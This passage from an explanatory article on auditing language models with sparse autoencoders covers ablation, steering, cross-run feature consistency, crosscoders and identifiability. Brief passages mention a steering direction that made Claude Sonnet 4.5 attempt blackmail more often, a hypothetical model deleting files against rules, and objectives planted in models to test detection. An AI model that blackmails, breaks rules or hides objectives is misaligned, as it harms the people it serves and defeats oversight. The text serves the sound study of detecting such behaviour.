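An auditor cares more about behaviour, such as answering wrongly, than about the score of a single word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether features that predict a wrong answer also help to cause it. They used about 1.5 million prompts, made from eight sets of multiple-choice questions with several wordings and answer orders.

SAE features predicted wrong answers moderately well, with an average AUC of about 0.72 at the last token of the prompt. Many of these features tracked the format instead of the error. For example, some were more active whenever the correct answer was labelled A. The researchers therefore excluded features that depended heavily on the answer letter, the prompt's wording, the order of the options or the topic. They then selected 55 of the remaining features whose directions suggested an influence on the answer.

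They then set each selected feature to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one of three amounts. Doing this on the question or the answer options changed the logit gap between the correct option and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. Changing the selected features also corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, while changing the random ones corrected 0.058%.

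Both differences are statistically clear, but across 41,280 trials the changes corrected only 35 answers and made 36 correct answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, changing the selected features affected the gap less than changing random ones.

Features from an adapted version of HalluSAE, an older method, moved the gap by 1.76 at the last token, over ten times as much as the selected features did. But the test did not show that they corrected more answers than the other features, and 95.5% of the features the method used had failed the check for format and topic effects. So a feature can change the scores a lot without controlling whether the answer is right.

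A feature might predict errors because it is active on hard or ambiguous questions, in which case turning it down wouldn't make the questions easier. The same could be true of a feature that predicts deception, if it is active in situations where the model tends to deceive.

### Pushing the same feature harder

Nourbakhsh and colleagues steered at several strengths, but researchers often check a label at only one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that using a single strength can hide what a feature does. In the small model Qwen3 1.7B, they steered a feature labelled as AI self-disclaimers, such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", while asking the model about its identity. They collected 96 answers at each strength.

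| Steering strength (α) | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers the usual check flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% |

Adding the feature made disclaimers rarer, which should not happen if the feature simply produced them. At +500, the model instead wrote in the voice of a philosopher, claiming to be "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature only in the range where it is normally active.

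The damage to the text weakens this conclusion. The usual check for very short answers and repeated words or characters found no problems at +500. A stricter check, which also looks for repeated phrases and a small vocabulary, found only 12 of the 96 answers intact, compared with 89 without steering. Much of the apparent second meaning may therefore be the model repeating itself.

A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting it lowered the rate of disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as its label would suggest, but also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text stayed almost as varied as before. The researchers screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind, so it isn't clear how common they are.

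The same study subtracted three features at once, whose labels concerned philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left a tomato soup recipe intact. Subtracting all three produced recipes with meaningless codes in place of ingredients and instructions. Across six prompts, a strict check found such codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced them in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features produced none in 360. The damage therefore depended on the directions, not just on the size of the change.

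Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call the three features individually replaceable but jointly necessary, though "necessary" seems too strong. They subtracted a fixed amount everywhere, whether or not the features were active. A philosophy feature is probably not very active on a soup recipe, so ablating it (setting it to zero) would have removed little. The experiment may therefore show the effect of pushing the features to negative values, which they cannot normally take, rather than the effect of removing them.

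### Why successful steering can mislead

Large values of α give the later layers activations unlike those they learned to process, so the layers' response may reveal little about how they normally work. When α equals the length of the activation, adding a direction at right angles to the activation makes it 41% longer and turns it by 45 degrees. In Qwen, steering the philosophy feature at −1,000 made the activations 1.57 times as long and turned them by about 50 degrees. At that size, even random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

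Steering can be less destructive than this. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a feature for describing AI capabilities, at a little under 30% of the typical activation length, brought that subject into 50% to 80% of answers on unrelated tasks. About 83% of the answers remained intact by the stricter check. This is convincing evidence that the direction can produce the behaviour.

But a feature that can produce a behaviour may have played no part in a particular case of it. Adding the "desperate" direction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmail more often, but a model might also attempt blackmail because it is following an instruction or playing a role. Some directions also act directly on the scores of output words. If a feature's direction raises the scores of bridge-related words this way, adding enough of it will turn any conversation to bridges, however the model normally chooses a subject.

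### Before writing "because of feature X"

An audit report that attributes a behaviour to a feature should include at least the following:

1. How strongly the feature was active in the cases at issue, and in similar cases without the behaviour.
2. The rate of the behaviour with and without ablation, measured over many runs, with the reconstruction error left in place. A change in a token's score isn't enough if the claim is about deleting files.
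3. The same comparison for random directions of equal size and for other features that were about equally active.
4. The effect of the ablation on unrelated tasks, including a check for repeated phrases and a shrinking vocabulary.
5. The results of steering at several strengths within the feature's normal range.
6. A repeat of the main test on new wordings that the auditor didn't use to choose the feature.

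As an invented example, suppose a model deletes files in 30 of 100 runs. Ablating the "ignoring rules" feature lowers this to 12, while ablating comparable features lowers it to 26 and ablating random directions lowers it to 29. Other tasks are unaffected, and the results hold for new wordings. The auditor can then report that this feature caused about 14 of the 30 deletions (26 minus 12), at least on tasks like these. The results don't establish whether "ignoring rules" is the right name for the feature.

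If the ablation has no effect, the auditor should first check that the feature was active, then remove related features too. If only steering has an effect, the auditor can report that the direction can cause deletions, but not that it caused the ones under investigation.

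## Do the same features turn up in another dictionary or another model?

Some features do, but often fewer than half. When researchers trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values, the share of features that appeared in both dictionaries ranged from over 90% for some small dictionaries to 30% for a large one. Features also carry over only partly from one model to another. A dictionary built from four models left 59% of the variance unexplained in one new model and 73% in another.

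Suppose an auditor reports that an "ignoring rules" feature caused 14 of 30 file deletions. A second auditor can load the same dictionary and repeat the ablation, which checks the experiment but not the dictionary. If a newly trained SAE has no such feature, the first result still holds for one direction in the model, but it is harder to argue that the model has a separate unit for ignoring rules. This variation between dictionaries weakens claims of absence even more, because an auditor may report that no deception feature was active only because that training run didn't happen to learn one.

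### Matching two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so the fifth feature of one SAE may correspond to the nine-thousandth of another. To pair them up, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every direction in the first dictionary and every direction in the second. Here are invented similarities for two dictionaries, A and B, with three features each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
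|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The simplest rule pairs each feature in A with its most similar feature in B. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. With the usual similarity threshold of 0.7, two of the three features have a match.

A stricter rule allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. In this example, it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.85. Only A1 now passes the threshold, so the share of matched features falls from 67% to 33%.

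Some researchers report an average instead of a share. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is

MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over one-to-one pairings

where n is the number of pairs. In the example, it is 1.85 ÷ 3, or about 0.62. An MCC of 0.62 and a share of 33% describe the same two dictionaries, so it is easy to see a disagreement between two studies that only used different measures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this problem by defining several measures to report together.

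On real dictionaries, the two matching rules mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of matches with either rule. The simpler rule can still mislead when one direction is close to many others. Bal found a few SAE directions in his audit of GPT-2 that were each the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

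A similarity of 0.7 is far too high to arise by chance, since two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But the directions are still far from identical, because only about half the squared length of one lies along the other (0.7² = 0.49). Features matched above the threshold do tend to behave alike. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of matched features token by token and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

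### How many features two training runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector and decoder direction both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

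Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of features unique to one dictionary. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. The trend suggested that some features would remain unique no matter how many SAEs the researchers trained.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activations well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but an auditor can't conclude that a feature will recur just because its label is good.

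Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and so did SAEs that allowed more active features per token. Longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. The overlap figures of more than 90% come from earlier work with smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

Public SAEs can make features look more repeatable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random initialization. Researchers who match features between layers in that collection may therefore find more agreement than they would between SAEs initialized independently.

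Later results show that how many features recur depends heavily on the SAE's settings. Lim and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia 70M, with 8,192 features each. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features recurred in all three runs. With 128 active features the share was 56%, and with 256 it was 3%. At 256, most features hardly ever fired, and only about 16% of the rest recurred. The model's activations have 512 entries, so a code with 256 active features is no longer very sparse, and an SAE relies on sparsity to select one description of an activation over another.

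An SAE can score well on the usual quality measures and still have this problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token version, but only 2% of its features had a close match in that version by Paulo and Belrose's test. At 50 million tokens, 29% of the BatchTopK SAE's features had a close match, compared with 47% for a ReLU SAE.

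Even these shares may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues give three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the features have the same position in both dictionaries (feature 2,782 matches feature 2,782, for instance). This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random numbers, so part of the agreement may come from a shared starting point. The third pair shows the risk of reusing labels. It matches a feature for medical topics in the small-data SAE with one for mathematical expressions and code, at a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6.

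### Can training make features more repeatable?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency. They recommend measuring it routinely, because features that recur can keep their labels from one SAE to the next. With TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, they reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of about 0.80.

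Part of their argument is a mathematical guarantee. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions, and no two different codes with at most k active features give the same activation. If the data is varied enough, any two dictionaries that reproduce it perfectly using at most k active features per activation must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. Real SAEs leave a reconstruction error, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that large dictionaries don't inevitably differ.

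The 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what an auditor should expect, because Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept those with the highest consistency across three runs. Their dictionaries were also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and came from a different part of the model. The two studies disagree about which type is more stable. TopK SAEs were more stable than standard L1 SAEs in Song and colleagues' tests, but less stable in Paulo and Belrose's. Song and colleagues' tuning may explain the difference, but nobody has settled this.

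Low agreement between runs doesn't always mean the features are wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 entries in an artificial test with 80 known features. The SAEs matched the known features closely, with an MCC of 0.95, but the MCC between SAEs was only 0.77. An SAE with more entries than it needs can represent one underlying feature in several acceptable ways, and the representation it learns varies between runs.

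Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, tie each direction to typical examples in the data so that different training runs have less freedom to diverge. Song and colleagues warn that this restriction may make the SAE less able to represent the activations.

Researchers can also combine several ordinary SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and kept those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as a normal one and had more stable features. That stability is useful for a monitor that has to work for years. An auditor looking for something unusual might prefer the whole pool, because the selection discards features that appeared in only one run.

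Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. They used six simple statistics, such as how often a feature fires and how much it contributes to reconstruction, which together gave an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Perhaps crowded regions contain concepts important enough that every run learns many features for them.

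A predictor fitted to Pythia 70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small, its AUC was 0.77 when the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model and 0.41, worse than guessing, when they didn't. An auditor could use such a predictor to decide which findings most need a second training run, but it can't replace that run.

### Are the unstable features the ones an auditor needs?

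Rare features recur less reliably on average. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. Between these extremes, frequency predicts stability poorly. Lim and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.61 using frequency alone, and Paulo and Belrose found many unshared features that fired more often than shared ones.

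Lim and colleagues also excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. At least 16% of the features in Song and colleagues' dictionary fired less often than that. A feature for a hidden behaviour with a narrow trigger would probably be excluded, so the good results for single-run prediction may not apply to it.

Gerasimov and colleagues describe unstable features in the most detail. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match for each feature. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average feature recurred in about 75% of runs. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

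The unstable features fired on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to spelling, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automated labels and in 11% of the stable features' labels. Removing unstable features also harmed the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

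This is reassuring for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 handles ordinary text, but less so for an auditor, because an average over ordinary text gives almost no weight to rare events. If removing a feature raises the prediction loss by 5 on one token in a million, it raises the average loss by only 0.000005, even if the model does something dangerous on that token. A particular string of characters might well trigger a hidden behaviour, and unstable features tend to pick up that kind of pattern.

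Instability also doesn't mean that the underlying information is missing from the other run. Suppose the first SAE learns three directions at right angles, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second learns

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

These features are also at right angles to one another, and the two sets span the same space. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the SAEs share no features.

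Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2 is of this kind. The unstable directions from one run spanned nearly the same space as those from another, although the individual directions differed. An auditor who can't find the first run's feature in a second dictionary can therefore try to rebuild its direction from several of that dictionary's features and repeat the ablation with that direction. But by the researchers' measure, the unstable features occupied about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a direction lies in that space doesn't narrow the search much.

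### Using a base model's SAE on a fine-tuned version

Developers fine-tune their models repeatedly, and training a new SAE each time would take a lot of compute. The old SAE will run on the new version, because fine-tuning doesn't change the number of dimensions in the activations. Whether its features are still useful depends on how the fine-tuning changed the model.

If fine-tuning made more use of directions the model already had, features learned before fine-tuning can reveal the change, as the toxic persona feature did. A new direction would instead end up in the reconstruction error or activate vaguely similar features. This could have happened in *AuditBench*, where the SAE was trained before the faults were planted.

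When fine-tuning adds a rare direction that the SAE misses, the average reconstruction error barely rises. In an invented example, the squared error is usually 20 per token, and fine-tuning adds a new direction of length 3 on one token in a thousand. If the SAE misses the direction completely, the error rises by 9 on those tokens, but the average rises only from 20 to 20.009. An auditor is more likely to detect the change by comparing the error on individual tokens before and after fine-tuning, or by training a second dictionary on the error itself.

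### Crosscoders and the differences they invent

A crosscoder is an SAE variant that learns one shared dictionary for several models or layers. To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers run both on the same text and give both activations to one encoder. The encoder produces a single code z, and each model has its own decoder:

x̂(base) = D(base)z and x̂(tuned) = D(tuned)z

Each feature therefore has two directions, one per model, and the length of each direction shows how much that model uses the feature. If the length is near zero in the base model but not in the tuned model, fine-tuning appears to have added the feature, and auditors want to find such features.

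The original crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. The penalty on a feature is λ times its strength times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, one for each model, so each model's contribution is penalized separately. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the tuned model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's. With λ = 0.4, the penalty shrinks each contribution by 0.2, stopping at zero. The crosscoder therefore records 0.8 for the tuned model and 0 for the base model. An auditor would report the feature as new, although the base model already had a weak version of it.

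In 2025, Minder and colleagues reported that L1 crosscoders produce misleading model-specific features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) cites this finding as a reason to use BatchTopK instead. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, so in the example it could record the correct values of 1 and 0.15. The auditor still has to decide how short a direction must be before the feature counts as absent from a model.

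### A reference atlas built from several models

A crosscoder for two models doesn't help with a third. Wu and Che therefore built what they call a reference feature atlas, a dictionary that several models share and that an auditor can reuse for new ones. They used five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. To test the method on models the atlas hadn't seen, they trained two atlases of 65,536 features each, one without Mistral and one without Qwen.

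The encoder reads the activations of all four reference models on a text and produces one code z. To attach a new model with activation h, the auditor keeps the atlas fixed and fits only a linear decoder D that predicts h from z. What remains is

r = h − Dz

and the auditor trains a second, smaller SAE on r. The first dictionary describes what the new model has in common with the reference models, and the second describes what is left over. Fitting D takes little computation, but the auditor has to run all four reference models on every text.

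Some shared features had the expected effect in the new models. Wu and Che chose atlas features related to refusal and steered the models with the directions that D assigned to those features. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

The atlas only partly matched the new models, leaving 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations unexplained and 73% in Qwen's. For the models it was trained on, the figure ranged from 31% to 53%, with Qwen the highest. The leftover part r therefore contains much that isn't peculiar to the new model. A feature in the second dictionary might represent a hidden aim, or something ordinary that the atlas failed to reconstruct.

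Wu and Che then planted three objectives in separate copies of Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each copy, they trained the second SAE on transcripts with and without the planted behaviour, and ranked its features by how much more active they were when the behaviour was present. They repeated this with three random seeds for each model. In all six runs, each of the three objectives had a matching feature ranked first.

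They also retrained two rival methods, an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder that compared Mistral with Llama, but only for Mistral. The best relevant feature ranked 12th on average with the SAE and 9th with the crosscoder. An auditor who reads the top 20 features would probably have found the objective with either of these or with the atlas method. The rivals' top features also separated the two kinds of transcript slightly better than the atlas method's did.

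The training text may also partly explain the ranking. The second SAE was trained on 360 transcripts, many of them about the planted objective, while each rival was trained on 400 million tokens. If most of those tokens were general text, the rivals would have been much less likely to learn a feature for mousse. An ordinary SAE trained on the same 360 transcripts would be a fairer comparison.

All three methods started from transcripts that already showed the behaviour, so the test shows only that the atlas method can locate the internal directions behind a known behaviour, which is useful for intervening on it. It does not show that the method would find an unknown behaviour.

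Suppressing the six most relevant directions eliminated the planted behaviour in all six combinations of model and objective. The behaviour's average rate was 59% at a strength of −14, 5% at −15 and zero at −16. Wu and Che checked that the rate stayed at zero on unrelated prompts, but this check can't detect damage to the text, because a broken answer doesn't mention Lunaria Mousse either. They acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic.

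The choice of reference models also affects what counts as unusual. In the unmodified Qwen, the second dictionary contained a group of features for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law and order. Suppressing them reduced the share of Qwen's answers on social issues that were framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che warn that another set of reference models might share this framing, so it would no longer stand out. The comparison would also miss a fault that all the reference models share, such as a tendency to flatter users.

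## Is there one correct set of features to find?

SAEs have not found a single correct set of features, and nobody knows whether one exists. Repeated runs of an improved SAE agree almost perfectly on artificial data built from a known list of directions, but on a real language model they agree on only a little over half of the active features. Larger dictionaries also split or combine the features of smaller ones, and even the largest leave out part of each activation.

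A true feature basis would be unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of units canonical. With a canonical set, an auditor who reported that "no deception feature was active" would be describing the model and not just a particular dictionary.

### When an activation has only one short code

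Suppose that the correct dictionary is already known. There are still many ways to write an activation with 768 entries as a sum of directions from a list of 49,152. A classical theorem gives a condition under which only one of these codes is the shortest. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, measured by cosine similarity without its sign. A code with s active features is the only one that short if

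s < (1 + 1/μ)/2

*An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012) gives the result in this form. The proof assumes that two different codes, each with at most s features, give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other then leaves at most 2s directions that cancel exactly. Directions with overlaps no larger than μ can cancel only if there are at least 1 + 1/μ of them, so if 2s is smaller than that, the second code can't exist.

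For the three colours in a plane, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the theorem covers only one active colour. When red and green are both active, their sum is the opposite of blue. If strengths can be negative, "minus one blue" describes the same activation with one colour instead of two.

The limit is also low for real dictionaries, because thousands of directions can't all avoid one another in a small space. Nguyen and Shin (2013), in *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, give the smallest possible overlap for K directions in n dimensions:

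μ ≥ √((K − n) / (n(K − 1)))

With 49,152 directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.036, so the theorem covers at most 14 active features. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE of this size, and it has about 42 active features per token on average.

Learned dictionaries are much further from the ideal than this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features of a Pythia 160M dictionary with a similarity of 0.74. One such pair lowers the limit to about 1.2, so the theorem covers only one active feature.

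Codes longer than these limits may still be unique, because the theorem has to hold for every possible combination of features, and most combinations may be much easier to tell apart than the worst one. For random directions, the number of active features that can be recovered grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions. But the directions in an SAE aren't random, so neither result settles whether its codes are unique.

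### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn the dictionary and the codes together, which is harder. Suppose two features always occur together, in varying proportions. Their activations fill a plane, and any two different directions in that plane describe them equally well. More examples of the same pair don't help. But if the first feature sometimes occurs with a third one instead, those activations fill a second plane, and the two planes intersect along the first feature's direction. The data must therefore include each feature in combination with different others.

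Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out how much variety in the data is enough to recover the features uniquely. They assume, as Song and colleagues' guarantee does, that no two codes with at most k active features give the same activation. Under that assumption, k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k features are enough. For three features taken two at a time, that is nine examples. For 49,152 features taken 42 at a time, there are about 10^146 combinations, far more than the 300 million tokens on which Leask and colleagues trained their SAE.

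This condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that far fewer combinations can be enough, and that some directions can be recovered from noisy data even when the dictionary as a whole fails the usual condition. An auditor might therefore be able to identify some features uniquely but not others. This would fit the finding that many GPT-2 features recur in nearly every training run while others almost never do, though differences in training could also explain it.

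Results about SAEs in particular depend on assumptions about the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified training method does recover them if the data follow a certain statistical model. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that recovery also generally fails when the network has too few neurons for the properties it represents. All three papers assume that true features exist, so their proofs can't show that a language model has any.

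### Similar dictionaries, different codes

Two auditors with nearly the same dictionary can still find different features active on the same token. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that this can happen and measure how often it does. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on activations from Pythia 160M and on noiseless artificial activations made from 4,096 random directions. They then matched the features of two runs and measured their overlap as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

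They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with three variants. AbsTopK allows negative strengths, so one entry can represent a direction and its opposite. The iSAE (identifiable SAE) adds a penalty that keeps directions nearly perpendicular to each other if they might be active together. The iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with five steps, each correcting the one before.

| SAE | Similarity of directions, artificial data | Overlap of active features, artificial data | Similarity of directions, Pythia | Overlap of active features, Pythia |
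|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Two runs of the TopK SAE on Pythia have an overlap of 0.398, which means they agree on about 23 of the 40 active features, even though their matched directions have an average similarity of 0.81. Comparing only the directions would make these SAEs look more repeatable than they are.

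The ordinary TopK SAE did badly on the artificial data, even though that data had a correct set of features to find. Disagreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a model has no true features, because the SAE may have failed to find them.

The iSAE-ME result is harder to interpret. It was nearly perfect on the random directions, and on Pythia it reconstructed activations best of the four, yet its runs agreed least. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which may stop at different solutions in different runs. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't sums of a few directions from any list of 4,096, in which case there is no single correct list for the runs to find. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

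### Splitting and combining

In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into one feature for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Splitting alone doesn't rule out indivisible units, because a large enough dictionary might reach features that don't split further.

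But larger dictionaries also combine features, which can make their units less elementary. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the nine combined features because fewer are active at a time, even though the network represents only six properties.

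To see whether this happens, the team trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each direction. For example, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Its entries were also similar to the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, which we would expect if large dictionaries combine what small ones list separately.

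The parts usually made sense. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists.

A model may use a direction as a whole even if a researcher can divide it. The Einstein direction might overlap with "German" because the two concepts are related, without later layers using that part separately. Removing only the "German" part and then asking the model about Einstein's nationality and his physics would help to test this. If the answer about nationality changed and the one about physics didn't, the model would probably be using the parts separately.

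### How "animal" stops firing on dogs

Absorption comes from the same preference for short codes. Suppose a model has one direction for "animal" and another for "dog", at right angles to each other and each of length one:

animal = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1)

Every dog is an animal, so a text about a dog has the activation (1, 1), while a text about a cat has (1, 0). A dictionary with the two original directions reconstructs the dog text's activation by activating both features at strength 1. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, is 2.

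Another dictionary replaces "dog" with a merged direction, (1, 1)/√2, which also has length one. This feature alone represents the dog text, at strength √2, so the penalty is 1.41. The cat text has a penalty of 1 with either dictionary, and both dictionaries reconstruct the two texts exactly. The loss is therefore lower for the dictionary with the merged direction, although the model uses the original two directions.

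The "animal" feature now must not activate on dogs. An ordinary SAE encoder can do this by subtracting the second entry of the activation from the first, which gives 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog. Anyone who looks at the inputs that activate the feature will see cats, horses and birds and label it "animal". In the same way, a general "deception" feature could fail to activate on fraud because a more specific feature activates instead.

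A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it still limits how many features are active. If it can use only one feature here, the merged direction reconstructs the dog text exactly, while "animal" or "dog" alone leaves a squared error of 1. Bal reports that Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs for real language models, and that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't solve it.

### Nested dictionaries as a repair

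Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent this. Training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose the first part has room only for an "animal" feature. The first part's squared error on a dog text is 2 if that feature doesn't fire and 1 if it does, so the loss favors firing on dogs.

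The repair has its own drawback. If half the animals are dogs, the single direction that best fits the cat and dog texts together leans about 32 degrees from (1, 0) towards "dog". The "animal" feature then fires on all animals, but its direction includes some of what is specific to dogs. Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced Matryoshka SAEs for language models in 2025, reported less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction.

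Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs from seven families, including these. They argue that features should form a basis of "atomic interpretable units", and they measured how well the SAEs met five requirements they derived for such a basis. Each feature must stand for one concept, no two features may stand for the same concept, every concept must have a feature, every feature must be used, and only a few may be active at once.

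They paid particular attention to dominant features, which account for the largest share of total activation strength. To test a label, they gave a language model three texts on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to rank them by activation using only the label. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model got the order right for 61.8% of the questions about the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of those about the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs.

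Matryoshka SAEs had a larger gap than average, with accuracy of 61.6% for the most dominant quarter of features and 4.0 percentage points higher for the rest. The gap was 5.1 points for TopK and 5.9 for BatchTopK, while JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang caution that the JumpReLU result may reflect the large number of active features their settings allowed. So nesting may reduce absorption, but it doesn't remove the difference in label quality between dominant features and others.

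### One direction under several labels

Dominant features also had more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted how many other features matched each one with a similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many matches as the average active feature.

Some of these near-duplicates fire in different places but have similar effects, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In the pair with a similarity of 0.74, for example, one feature fires mostly on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test texts, but only seven times on the same token. When the researchers added each direction to prompts on which neither feature was active, both made the word "aim" more likely, by 0.56 and 0.61 logits on average. Their effects across the vocabulary were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of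 0.94.

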